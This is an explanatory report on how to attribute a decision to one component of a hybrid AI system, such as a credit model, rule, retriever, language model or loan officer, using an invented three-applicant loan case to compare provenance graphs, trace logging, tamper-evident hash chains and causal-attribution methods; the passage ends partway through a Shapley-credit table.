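# Disclosing which component of a hybrid AI system made a decision

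## What a hybrid decision system is, and four meanings of "which part decided"

A hybrid decision system combines different kinds of parts to reach a decision: statistical models trained on data, rules written by people, documents retrieved by search, and people. Banks use such systems to decide on credit, and employers use them to sort job applicants. The applicant gets one answer, often with a letter. If the answer is no, it matters to her which part produced it, because each part can be challenged in a different way. A score may rest on wrong data, a rule may be unlawful or badly drafted, and a clerk may be willing to look again. Before an operator can tell her truthfully which part decided, it has to settle what "which part decided" means and then find out.

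### The components

A component is one part of such a system, and the pipeline is the arrangement of components that a case passes through to reach a decision. Five kinds of component are common. A learned model takes facts about a case and returns a number or a category, using a formula learned from past data rather than written by hand. A rule is a written condition with a fixed consequence. A retriever searches a store of documents and returns the passages that match. It doesn't reach a verdict, but it controls what the next component has to work with. A language model reads and writes text, so it can extract facts from a file, give its own verdict, or draft the letter. A human reviewer can do any of these tasks or refuse to do them.

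Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, uses "decider" for anything that turns the available information into a choice, whether a person, a static rule or a language-model agent. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, model a pipeline in which each component *i* produces an output *o<sub>i</sub>* from the outputs that feed it and its own randomness, which is zero for a rule and usually nonzero for a language model. A fixed function *g* then turns all the outputs into the decision, *d* = *g*(*o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o<sub>n</sub>*).

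The function *g* is the control logic that, according to *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), determines which component processes an input, what context that component receives and how the results combine. It is easy to overlook because it is ordinary program code, and people don't usually think of it as deciding anything.

### Ways of joining them

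The simplest way to join components is in a sequence, where each one works on the output of the one before. Errors carry forward from one component to the next, so the component that returns a wrong answer may have made no error itself.

An override can replace the decision other components reached, such as a lender's rule against lending to minors, whatever their score. A gate only lets another component's output through or blocks it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls the usual version "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". For example, a language model might propose sending a refund, and a rule admits the proposal or refuses it with a reason. A router chooses which model will handle a request before any answer exists. One telephone-triage system in the same catalogue sends only the delicate judgements about emergency signs to its stronger model.

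In sign-off, a person acts last. The term covers two different arrangements that look the same on a diagram. In an admissions example from Handschuh and colleagues, rules settle two of three student files. A language model assesses the third and its assessment goes to an admissions officer as a non-binding note, so the officer makes the decision. In other organisations, the officer confirms a decision the software has already made.

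A hybrid system can also combine verdicts given in parallel. In what Handschuh and colleagues call a "Fail-Safe Union", several sources each give a verdict, such as whether to release, hold or block a payment, and the strictest one wins. A source that fails to answer counts as a vote for caution. Their program also lists, in a separate field, every source whose verdict matched the final outcome. This is about the simplest form of attribution, a claim about which component produced a result.

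One and the same component can decide a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the join. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt, and modelled three ways of fitting it in:

- In the lightest design the tool takes in applications and filters out people who miss a mandatory requirement. Staff still assess everyone else.
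- In the middle design the tool's scores replace the independent scores that the recruiter and hiring manager used to bring to their selection meeting. The meeting survives, but it now starts from a machine ranking.
- In the fullest design the meeting is gone too. A cut-off on the ranking excludes everyone below it, and no human assessor ever sees those people.

All three designs use the same tool. Brännström and colleagues derived these results from the structure of the process before the tool was in place, so the results show where a human could still have stepped in. They don't show how often recruiters in the middle design would depart from the ranking, which is an empirical question.

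### One loan, three applicants

This report uses one invented case from here on. A bank runs two checks on every loan application and declines the application if it fails either one. A credit model scores the applicant's risk from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 or more is a fail. A rule checks the file for an open bankruptcy, and finding one is also a fail. After a decline, a retriever fetches passages from the bank's lending policy, a language model uses them to draft the refusal letter, and a loan officer confirms the decision and sends the letter. The bank's policy names the officer as the person who decides and allows her to send a file back.

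Three people apply. Applicant A scores 0.82 and has an open bankruptcy. Applicant B scores 0.82 and has none. Applicant C scores 0.40 and has an open bankruptcy. The officer confirms all three declines.

The parts of such a system are common in lending. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, describes how each bank chooses where to use scores in its lending process and sets cut-offs to suit its risk appetite. Automatic denial for bankruptcy is common enough that the Federal Reserve's official commentary on the US credit-discrimination rules has a paragraph on it.

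| Applicant | Which components ran? | Which one changed the outcome? | Which one had the authority? | Which one wrote the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.82, bankruptcy) | all five | neither check by itself | the officer | the language model |
| B (0.82, no bankruptcy) | all five | the credit model | the officer | the language model |
| C (0.40, bankruptcy) | all five | the bankruptcy rule | the officer | the language model |

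Applicant B could ask "which part decided?" and get four different replies, every one of them true.

### Which components ran

This question is about what happened, so it can be answered from a good log. The answer depends on the order of the pipeline as well as on the case. If the bank had checked for bankruptcy first and stopped there, the credit model would never have run on A or C, and A would not have received its 0.82.

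It is often impossible to tell from the output alone which part of a hybrid system made a decision. In the recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues examined, software scores most candidates' interview answers, but a human scores some instead. The human scorer lets earlier answers influence the scoring of later ones, while the software treats each answer separately. Both kinds of score go into the same template, so a recruiter looking at it cannot tell whether software or a human scored a candidate's answers.

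Running is also a weak kind of involvement, because a component can run without affecting the decision. One of the failure patterns Handschuh and colleagues list is the "Decorative Check", a test whose result is computed and stored but never read by anything downstream. It appears in every log but has never changed a case. They also describe the reverse failure, in a comparison system built for a hackathon. A function outside the rules rewrote a language model's verdicts before the rules received them, and it entered a "yes" whenever the model was unreachable. The only trace was a note in the free-text reason. Anyone working from the verdicts the rules received would have credited the model with answers it never gave.

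### Which one changed the outcome

In this sense, a component decided the case if the result would have been different had that component returned something else. If B's score were lowered to 0.40, B would get the loan, so the credit model made the difference. If C had no bankruptcy, C would get the loan, so the rule made the difference. A would still be declined if only the score or only the bankruptcy were corrected. Cases like A's, in which either component alone would have produced the outcome, are overdetermined, and dividing responsibility between the components requires a separate calculation.

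Such cases need not be rare. Handschuh and colleagues report a hackathon entry that screened 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have rejected. The language model alone paid 178 of the 300, and the code checks alone paid 89. When either could stop a payment, the system paid none. If the combined system used those same two sets of verdicts, only the code stopped 178 of the bad invoices, only the model stopped 89, and both stopped the remaining 33. About one in nine of the correct refusals would then resemble applicant A's. The test was small and the invoices were artificial, so the proportion will not carry over to lending, but the pattern can arise wherever two checks look for related problems.

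Two things must be specified before the question has an answer, and one is the outcome. Chaughule and colleagues insist that every attribution name its event, because a component can be the source of one event and not of another. The retriever did not affect whether the bank refused C, but it may have strongly affected which policy clause C's letter quotes.

The other is what happens when a component is absent. The table takes the officer's confirmation as given. If a decline could not go out without her signature, she would also be a necessary cause of all three refusals. That would be correct, but it would not explain to the applicants why the bank turned them down. The table also treats the score and the 0.70 cut-off as one component. If they are counted separately, B's refusal has two necessary causes, because the same score would have passed with a cut-off of 0.85.

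### Which one had the authority

Authority concerns who was entitled to make the decision. It comes from the organisation's policies and delegations and from the law, so replaying the software will not reveal it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model makes a forecast, another system turns the forecast into a narrative, analysts pick the supporting evidence, and a committee approves the spending. All four shape the decision, but only the committee has the authority to make it.

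Tan adds that whoever or whatever makes a choice may have no power over how such choices are made in future. His examples are caches and schedulers, but the distinction also matters in lending. A learned policy that clears items from a computer's cache makes each choice itself but cannot change its own settings; humans install and maintain it. The loan officer is in a similar position. She may send C's file back, but she cannot drop the bankruptcy rule or move the cut-off. That power belongs to whoever sets the bank's credit policy.

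The person with formal authority over a decision may also have little control over it in practice. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems, including five bankers and loan officers who use automated underwriting. In those five jobs, the system approved or denied applications and the worker passed on the result. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that had followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters, in which they believed from experience that the system had missed something about the customer. The software gave them few ways to record the exception or change the recommendation. If the invented bank worked like theirs, "the officer" would be the wrong entry in the authority column for C, even if the bank's policy gave the officer authority. The five interviews show that this happens in lending, but not how common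 it is.

### Which one wrote the explanation

The language model drafted all three letters after the decline and had no part in the refusals it describes. Chaughule and colleagues warn that the component that explains a case may not be the one that determined it. A fluent letter is therefore weak evidence about the decision. If the retriever fetched the bankruptcy clause for B, the model could write B a well-sourced paragraph about a bankruptcy that never happened.

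People end up in the same position. One banker told Lee and colleagues that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it", a role they call the "explainer-of-record". Customers ask the employee they are dealing with, who often has little more information than they do.

A letter that mentions only applicant A's high risk score would be accurate but could mislead her. Suppose she spends a year paying down her debts, brings the score to 0.40, and applies again with the bankruptcy still open. She would be refused again, because she would now be in the same position as applicant C. A letter that mentioned only the bankruptcy would be just as misleading, because resolving it would still leave her with a high risk score. Under US rules, according to the Federal Reserve's commentary, a lender that denies credit because of an automatic-denial factor must disclose that specific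 factor.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal to expose the whole pipeline, not only the model inside it, comes fairly clearly from *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018). Singh, Cobbe and Norval observed that work on algorithmic accountability concentrated on the inner workings of machine-learning models. But many consequential systems were chains of components run by different organisations, and the data usually could not be followed from one organisation to the next. A faulty sensor in one system could cause disruption several systems away, with no way to trace the disruption back to the sensor.

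As a remedy, they proposed keeping provenance records for decisions, which they compared to tracking goods through a supply chain. Provenance is a record of where something came from and what was done to it, and scientists already kept such records so that others could reproduce their computations. Decision provenance would record the inputs that led to each decision, the processing along the way, the organisations involved and the effects that followed.

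They hoped the records would let an investigator tell whether a bad decision began with a broken sensor, badly chosen data or a model applied where it did not belong. A regulator could check whether data had gone where it should. After a harm, the records would help identify the system that caused it and, through the system, the organisation that might be liable. They could also clear a firm that had acted properly. Individuals might see where their data would end up before handing it over. The records could also be used while a system was running, for instance to keep a model from processing data unlike the data it was trained on.

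Singh and colleagues acknowledged that the records might incriminate the organisations keeping them, and that capturing data flows consistently across company boundaries was an open research problem. They wrote that decision provenance "won't itself solve" the complexities of interconnected systems.

In the loan example, a complete provenance record would establish which components ran and who operated each one. For applicant A, it would show that a score above the cut-off and a bankruptcy match both led to the decline. It would not show whether either was necessary, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The record would, however, contain the information needed to work that out.

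Norval, Cobbe and Singh later widened their proposal in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021). They argued that technical transparency alone is often not enough and called for "reviewability", which requires records that are relevant to the kind of accountability at stake, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who are owed an account. They wanted the records to cover the choices people made in designing and deploying a system as well as the data that flowed through it. At the invented bank, that would include who picked 0.70 and why.

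## Recording what each component did

The hypothetical bank can find out which component mattered for applicant A only if it recorded her case while the components were running. It could use a format from provenance research, where researchers draw a graph of how each thing was produced, or from software engineering, where engineers who run large systems log each step with a time and an identifier. Neither format was originally developed for language models, and some parts are still awkward to apply to them.

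### Applicant A's case as a provenance graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, adopted a general model of provenance in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), which defines the model, sorts everything into three types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a number or a letter. An activity takes time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software. This sense of "agent" is much wider than "AI agent", which usually means a language model that acts through tools.

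Seven relations connect these types. Their names are in the past tense because a provenance record covers only what has happened.

- `used`: an activity took in an entity.
- `wasGeneratedBy`: an entity came out of an activity.
- `wasInformedBy`: one activity used something another activity produced.
- `wasDerivedFrom`: an earlier entity influenced the making of a later one.
- `wasAssociatedWith`: an agent had a role in an activity.
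- `wasAttributedTo`: an agent bears responsibility for an entity.
- `actedOnBehalfOf`: an agent did work for another agent, which keeps some responsibility for the result.

Applicant A's case has six activities:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Associated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| scoring | A's file | score of 0.82 | credit model |
| bankruptcy check | A's file | bankruptcy match | rule software |
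| combining | score, match | decline | lending software |
| policy search | decline, lending policy | passages | retriever |
| drafting | decline, passages | draft letter | language model |
| confirming | decline, draft letter | sent letter | loan officer |

The table can be drawn as a graph with 22 arrows: ten for `used`, six for `wasGeneratedBy` and six for `wasAssociatedWith`. One more arrow records that the officer acted on behalf of the bank.

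The record can also include the 0.70 cut-off. Moreau and Missier let a record identify the plan an agent was following, and they treat the plan as an entity with its own history. The bank can therefore attach its credit policy to the combining step and separately record who wrote the policy and when. Norval and colleagues wanted a reviewable record to include design choices of this sort.

Applicant B's graph would have the same arrows, because the bankruptcy check also ran on B's file and the combining step used its result, "no match". To tell the two cases apart, an auditor has to read the values stored in the entities and know how the combining step treats them.

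The `wasDerivedFrom` relation does not settle which component made the decision. A derivation requires an activity that used one thing and generated another, but the first must also have influenced the second. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour during the work but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Under the standard, whoever writes the record decides whether there was influence. The bank could record A's decline as derived from both the score and the bankruptcy match, and PROV has no test that would prove it right or wrong.

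### Explanations generated from provenance

Moreau later worked on turning such graphs into explanations. According to King's College London, he and his colleague Trung Dong Huynh worked with researchers at the University of Southampton and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, to build a proof of concept over a couple of months. It was for an automated decision system that could explain its decisions at each step. They had in mind the right in European data-protection law to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, one of the Southampton researchers, said the explanations should "support rather than substitute human intervention".

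Their demonstrator runs on the Open Provenance website and features a fictional loan company. Its questions for the organisation concern how staff created, checked and deployed the decision pipeline. One question is whether the system performs well enough, and the generated answer is that a data engineer, staff member 259, assessed the pipeline and that its accuracy is 79.58%. Another is who did what, and the answer lists the engineer who selected the loan file, split the training data and fitted the model, and the manager, staff member 37, who approved the result.

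An auditor would want to know that the engineer who built the pipeline also assessed it, but this is clear only from reading the two answers together. The 79.58% figure is a measurement, and the company still has to decide whether it is satisfactory.

The sentences look like templates filled in with identifiers from the graph. If so, an answer can be false only if the graph or the template contains an error, which is an advantage over a letter drafted by a language model. But the answers can be no more informative than the graph. From these two answers, applicant A would learn who trained the model that scored her and who approved it. That is useful for holding the company to account, but she would still not know which check had stopped her application.

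### Traces and spans

Systems built on language models usually keep a simpler record. The system records each step as a span, which has a name, a start and end time, and the identifier of the span that called it. All spans from one case share a trace identifier. Software can follow these links to rebuild the order of events. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools accept, publishes conventions for what the spans should contain.

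OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give each operation a type. A call to a chat model is `chat`, a document search is `retrieval`, a tool call is `execute_tool` and a call to an agent is `invoke_agent`. These types cover the invented bank's retriever and language model but not its credit model or bankruptcy rule, because the conventions have no predefined type for a credit score or a written rule. The bank could log those two as tools or invent its own type, but another bank might choose differently, and an auditor comparing their logs would have to work out what each had done.

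For a call to an agent, the conventions always require only the type of operation and the name of the provider. Even the provider name may be wrong, since many hosting services offer other companies' models through the same interface. Separate fields record the model the application requested and the model that produced the response. The second is only recommended, although it matters whenever a router or fallback may have changed the model.

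The conventions make recording the text of messages optional, largely for privacy. By default, A's trace could show that a certain model returned 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a certain time, but include none of the text of her letter. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, already required any tool that can capture prompts to let users turn capture off, because people may include personal information in prompts.

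The conventions also keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, listed changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and retrieval spans arrived only in version 1.40. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that they still had "Development" status there and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

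After a field is renamed, a search under the new name will miss every trace that used the old one. This is a small nuisance to an engineer fixing yesterday's fault, but more serious for someone investigating a loan from three years ago. A bank that expects to need its traces later should store each trace with the version of the conventions it used.

Companies are adopting the format anyway. Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that exports traces from its Claude platform to outside monitoring tools, as Smith reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Older or less common software needs more work. Supporting a single framework involves finding places where logging code can attach, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result, and repeating some of this whenever the framework changes, according to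 OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of that job, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

### What a log can establish

A complete trace would still not settle the question about applicant A. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what language-model agents do, and classifies the links in a trace by how anyone could know about them. A link is instrumented if software can log it, as when one step uses another step's output. Whether an outcome depended on a step must nearly always be inferred, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. A link is declared when, for example, a model cites a source for its own claim, and the survey regards this as the weakest kind.

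A's case contains all of these. The bank's software can log that the combining step used her score of 0.82. Someone would have to infer whether the decline depended on that score. If her letter gives the score as the reason, that is a declaration by the language model.

Wang and colleagues compare two ways of spending an auditing budget. They advise against logging every token, and recommend logging whole steps and spending the money on the ability to rerun cases, because even the most detailed log can't show whether a decision depended on a particular component.

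They also looked for ways of measuring how good a record is, and found that the field has no agreed ones. Four measures have names but no settled definitions:

- *Trace completeness* would be the share of what happened that appears in the trace. It is hard to measure because nobody can count events that went unrecorded. Researchers would need a test system that logs everything, so that they could score an ordinary trace against it.
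- *Dependency coverage* would be the share of real dependencies that the record captures. Researchers could establish the true ones by changing each candidate step and running the case again, at the cost of one rerun per candidate.
- *Temporal consistency* would count contradictions in timing, such as a component using a document after its withdrawal. This is the only measure that needs nothing beyond the trace.
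- *Provenance accuracy* would ask whether the recorded links are the right ones.

Accuracy causes the most trouble, because the same case can have several defensible graphs. One remedy discussed in the survey is to agree on the smallest graph that still explains the output, keeping only links that a rerun shows to be necessary. Wang and colleagues note that this would discard genuine overdetermination. Applicant A's smallest graph would contain the score or the bankruptcy but not both, so she would again learn about only one of the two obstacles she faced. Their other suggestions are to accept any graph from an agreed set, or to mark each link separately and give contested links less weight. Either would suit A better, provided the people who set the standard include cases like hers.

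The survey started with 15 works and followed citations from there, and no second coder independently checked its ratings. It shows that people working in this area have not agreed on measures, but it may have missed a proposal from outside that citation network.

### A record that someone could rerun

Mahale's draft paper *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (September 2026) starts with the calculations an investigator would need to attribute a decision and works backwards to what the record must contain. The resulting specification has four levels and twelve requirements, R1 to R12. Each level includes everything below it.

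| Level | What the record must add | What an auditor can then do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | technical documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses | monitor the system as a whole |
| L1 | R1 a case identifier and the order of steps; R2 the type of each step; R3 each step's inputs and outputs; R4 a versioned rule that produces the outcome without calling a model | reconstruct one case |
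| L2 | R5 the key behind each random choice; R6 the probabilities the model was choosing from; R7 the exact model, software and hardware; R8 the side effects of each tool; R9 the outside data each tool read, and when | rerun the case with one step changed |
| L3 | R10 traces kept as long as the documentation; R11 one accountable holder, or a shared identifier across companies; R12 the direction of each effect, and how often a derived figure was undefined | defend an attribution against a challenge |

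Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already deliver L1. This seems generous for tools that follow the OpenTelemetry defaults, which leave out message content. R3 requires the inputs and outputs of every step, or a hash of them (a kind of digital fingerprint) with the originals still retrievable.

The step from L1 to L2 matters most because it lets an auditor ask what would have happened if a component had produced a different output. This is easy to answer for Applicant A's refusal because ordinary program code combines the score and the bankruptcy match. An auditor who has both values and the combining rule can work out by hand how a different score would have affected the decision.

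Suppose instead that a language model read the score and the policy passages and gave the verdict itself. The auditor lowers the score, runs the model again, and gets an approval. The lower score may have caused the approval. But a language model usually picks each token at random from a set of probabilities, so it might have approved the original file on a second try. To separate the two explanations, the auditor has to repeat the case with the same random draws and only the score changed.

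R5 requires the system to compute each random draw from a key that may depend only on the case, the step and the rerun number. If the draw also depended on the order of calls, a rerun that skipped or added one call would receive different random numbers from that point on. Mahale shows in a small artificial example that a component with no influence can then have the same measured effect as the component that decided the case.

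A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it is set to pick the most probable token every time. Mahale cites an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt under that setting produced 80 different texts. The answers first differed at the 103rd token. They differed because the server processes requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers were the same. R7 is meant to let an auditor tell a difference caused by the changed score from one caused by the machine.

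The remaining L2 requirements concern the world outside the model. R8 requires the bank to declare in advance which tools are safe to run again, so that a rerun does not send applicant A a second refusal letter. R9 matters if her bankruptcy ends the following year. A rerun that looked her up in the live register would then find nothing, and the auditor would be comparing runs based on different facts.

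Mahale says that R5 takes no extra work to build in at the start but is impossible to add afterwards. Changing its software now won't let a bank recover the random draws behind last year's letters. The bank would have much the same problem with a register's contents on a given day, unless the register's keeper stores old versions, and with a hosted model that the provider has since withdrawn. By contrast, it could often work out the types of its old steps from their names.

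Someone who rents a model from another company may be unable to meet R5. The OpenTelemetry conventions have a field for a seed, a number sent with the request to fix the random draws, but they describe it only as making the same result "more likely". A single firm also can't meet R11 on its own, because every company in the chain has to cooperate.

No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale estimated its costs by reasoning, not measurement. Mahale also cautions that a conforming record makes attribution possible but does not make it accurate.

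### Detecting later changes

All of this assumes that nobody has edited the record. The bank holds its own logs, and it has a motive to alter them in its favor once an applicant sues. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. In the systems as described, whoever operates the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. This hardly matters to engineers looking for a fault in their own system, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on logs kept by the company under audit.

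The usual remedy is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a string. For applicant A the chain would work like this:

1. The bank writes its first entry, *e*<sub>1</sub>, "credit model returned 0.82". It joins the entry to an agreed starting value, *h*<sub>0</sub>, and computes *h*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>0</sub>, *e*<sub>1</sub>).
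2. It writes *e*<sub>2</sub>, "bankruptcy check returned a match", and computes *h*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>). Since *h*<sub>1</sub> went into the calculation, *h*<sub>2</sub> depends on both entries and on their order.
3. It does the same for every later entry. The most recent hash therefore depends on the whole log.
4. Every evening it sends the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service.
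5. Two years later the auditor asks for the log, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the hash from that evening. If someone has changed 0.82 to 0.92, *h*<sub>1</sub> comes out different, and so does every hash after it.

The fourth step is necessary because, without an outside copy, a dishonest employee could change the score and recompute the entire chain in seconds, and the new chain would pass every internal check. Someone could also cut off the last ten entries, and the shorter chain would still pass.

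A digital signature is a code that the signer produces with a private key and anyone can verify with the matching public key. If a bank signs its latest hash, it cannot easily deny later that the log was its own, and an intruder without the key cannot forge a replacement. But the bank could sign a rewritten log as easily as the original, so to protect an applicant from the bank, the signature and the date have to come from someone else.

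Even a well-anchored chain protects only the entries written to it. If the bank's software called the language model twice, discarded the first answer and logged only the second, the chain would still verify. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software numbers only the entries it writes. A separate record might reveal it, such as a bill from the model's provider for two calls. A change made before the evening's hash goes out also leaves no sign.

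Protecting a log against alteration preserves false entries as well as true ones. In the hackathon system that Handschuh and colleagues described, a function rewrote a language model's verdicts before the rules received them. If the log had recorded only what reached the rules, a hash chain would have preserved the altered verdicts and proved that nobody had changed them since they were logged. Wang and colleagues make a related point about inferred links, which is that protecting a record against alteration does not show that an inference about cause was correct.

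### Storage and privacy

Mahale estimates that about half of the requirements add almost no storage, because they change the content of the system's records with little effect on their size. Keeping the inputs and outputs of every step (R3) and the outside data that tools read (R9) takes more space as the number of cases grows.

R6 needs the most storage. Each time a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A 400-token letter therefore produces 40 million numbers, or about 80 megabytes at two bytes each, for perhaps two kilobytes of text. A bank that sent 100,000 such letters a year would add eight terabytes of records annually. R6 also accepts a summary of the probabilities, and Mahale expects providers to try to negotiate a weaker requirement. A record without the probabilities still allows attribution, but with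 wider margins of error on how much of a component's effect passed through later steps.

The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A full trace of A's case contains her financial file, her bankruptcy, the passages about it and the letter. Her file may appear twice, since both checks took it as input. If the trace goes to a general monitoring system, engineers who have no reason to see a loan application may be able to read hers. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, encrypting what remains, restricting access and setting dates for deletion. They acknowledge that this conflicts with tamper-evidence, because a verifier may need the material a company withholds.

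Hashes can partly protect the privacy of these records. The bank can put only a hash of each input and output into the chain and keep the contents elsewhere under tighter control. An auditor can then detect a missing or reordered step without reading anyone's file. But a hash doesn't hide a value well when few values are possible. The bankruptcy check has two possible results, so anyone could hash both and see which one matches. The bank therefore has to add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and keep that number secret along with the contents.

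If the bank later deletes A's file and the random numbers, the chain still verifies, but nobody can rerun the credit model on her case. Under R10, the bank would keep everything for as long as it must keep the technical documentation, which is ten years under the EU's AI Act. Data-protection law limits how long firms may hold personal data, and Mahale recognises that keeping traces for ten years raises a question under that law but does not answer it.

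## Calculating which component changed the outcome

Suppose the bank has kept a complete record of applicant A's case, and an auditor can rerun it with any component's output changed. The auditor still has to choose how to calculate which component changed the outcome, because several methods are in use and they give different results for the same refusal.

### The but-for test

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Chaughule and colleagues apply this test to pipelines by changing one component's output, keeping the others as they were in the trace, and checking whether the outcome changes. The same method settled the cases of applicants B and C earlier.

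The credit model is a but-for cause of B's refusal, and the rule is a but-for cause of C's. The but-for test fails for applicant A because neither check is a but-for cause of her refusal, although either one alone was enough to refuse her.

Some debugging tools for language-model agents have the same limitation. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to propose several small corrections to one step of a failed task, then reruns the later steps with each correction. The step scores 1 if any correction makes the task succeed and 0 if none does. Both of A's checks would score 0, so an engineer relying on the tool would find nothing to fix.

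### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers call the cause of one particular event its actual cause, to separate it from general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The best-known definitions come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who apply the but-for test in a "contingency", a situation slightly different from the one that occurred. If applicant A's bankruptcy check had returned "no match", her score of 0.82 would still have led to a refusal, but a score of 0.40 would have led to a loan. Her score therefore counts as a cause of the actual refusal. In a contingency where her score is low, the bankruptcy rule counts as a cause too, by the same reasoning.

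Without limits on contingencies, almost anything could count as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, but his throw didn't break it. The definitions exclude his throw by also requiring that the candidate cause still produce the outcome when other facts stay as they were, including the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

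The bank would have a case like this if it checked A for bankruptcy first and refused her without running the model. Under the but-for test, the rule would not be a cause, because without it the model would have run and refused her anyway. Under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, the rule is the cause and the model is not. A letter naming only the bankruptcy would be right about the cause, but it would not show A how to get the loan. An applicant usually needs to know both what caused the decision and what must change before the next one.

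In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern made causation a matter of degree. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. For applicant B's score, *k* is 0, so the degree is 1. For applicant A, one other check must change first, so the model and the rule each have a degree of 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

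These numbers are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 1.83 and the six voters' to 6, and A's add up to exactly 1 only by coincidence. A letter telling her that her score was "50% responsible" would be easy to misread. Chockler and Halpern also distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

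Halpern's 2015 revision tightened the rule on contingencies, so the auditor may hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them. Neither of A's checks is then a cause by itself, but each is part of a single cause. This describes her position better than two separate causes would, because she can't get a loan until both obstacles are removed.

The choice of version can matter more when a decision has more than two possible results. In an example adapted from Halpern, 19 models vote on whether to approve, refer or decline an application, and the vote is 17 to decline, 2 to approve and none to refer. Under the older versions, the two models that voted to approve are causes of the refusal, because if eight of the decliners had voted to refer, one approving model switching to refer would produce a tie. The 2015 version rules this out. Chaughule and colleagues used the 2005 version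 for their audit, so a reader comparing audits has to check which version each one used.

There are other definitions too. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern-Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them, and works through twelve formal definitions. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to prove any definition right. But his three versions agree wherever the but-for test finds a cause, so the results for applicants B and C don't depend on which version is used.

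### Null policies and Shapley credit

An auditor who wants shares that add up can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. Calculating it requires switching components off, so the auditor must first decide what the rest of the pipeline receives from a component that is off. Chaughule and colleagues call this the component's null policy. In their audit, a language model that is off gives no verdict, a gate that is off lets everything through, and a rule that is off never fires.

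Write *v*(*S*) for the probability of the outcome when only the components in the set *S* are on. With *n* components in total, the credit of component *i* is

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> ( |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ) × ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ),

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In plain terms, the auditor switches the components on one at a time, in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the probability when it comes on, and averages. The credits add up to the difference between the full pipeline and a pipeline with everything off. A component that pushes the other way, such as a gate that cancels refusals, gets negative credit.

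Applicant A's case has three players: the credit model, the bankruptcy rule and the loan officer. We assume that a check fails no one when it is off. The officer's null policy could be that the decline goes out anyway when no officer acts, or that nothing goes out without her signature. The table lists which component turns "not declined" into "declined" for each order in which the components are added.

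| Order of switching on | If a missing officer lets the decline through | If a missing officer means no decline |
|---|---|---|
| model, rule, officer | model | officer |
| model, officer, rule | model | officer |
| rule, model, officer | rule | officer |
| rule, officer, model | rule | officer |
| officer, model, rule | model | model |
| officer, rule, model | rule | rule |
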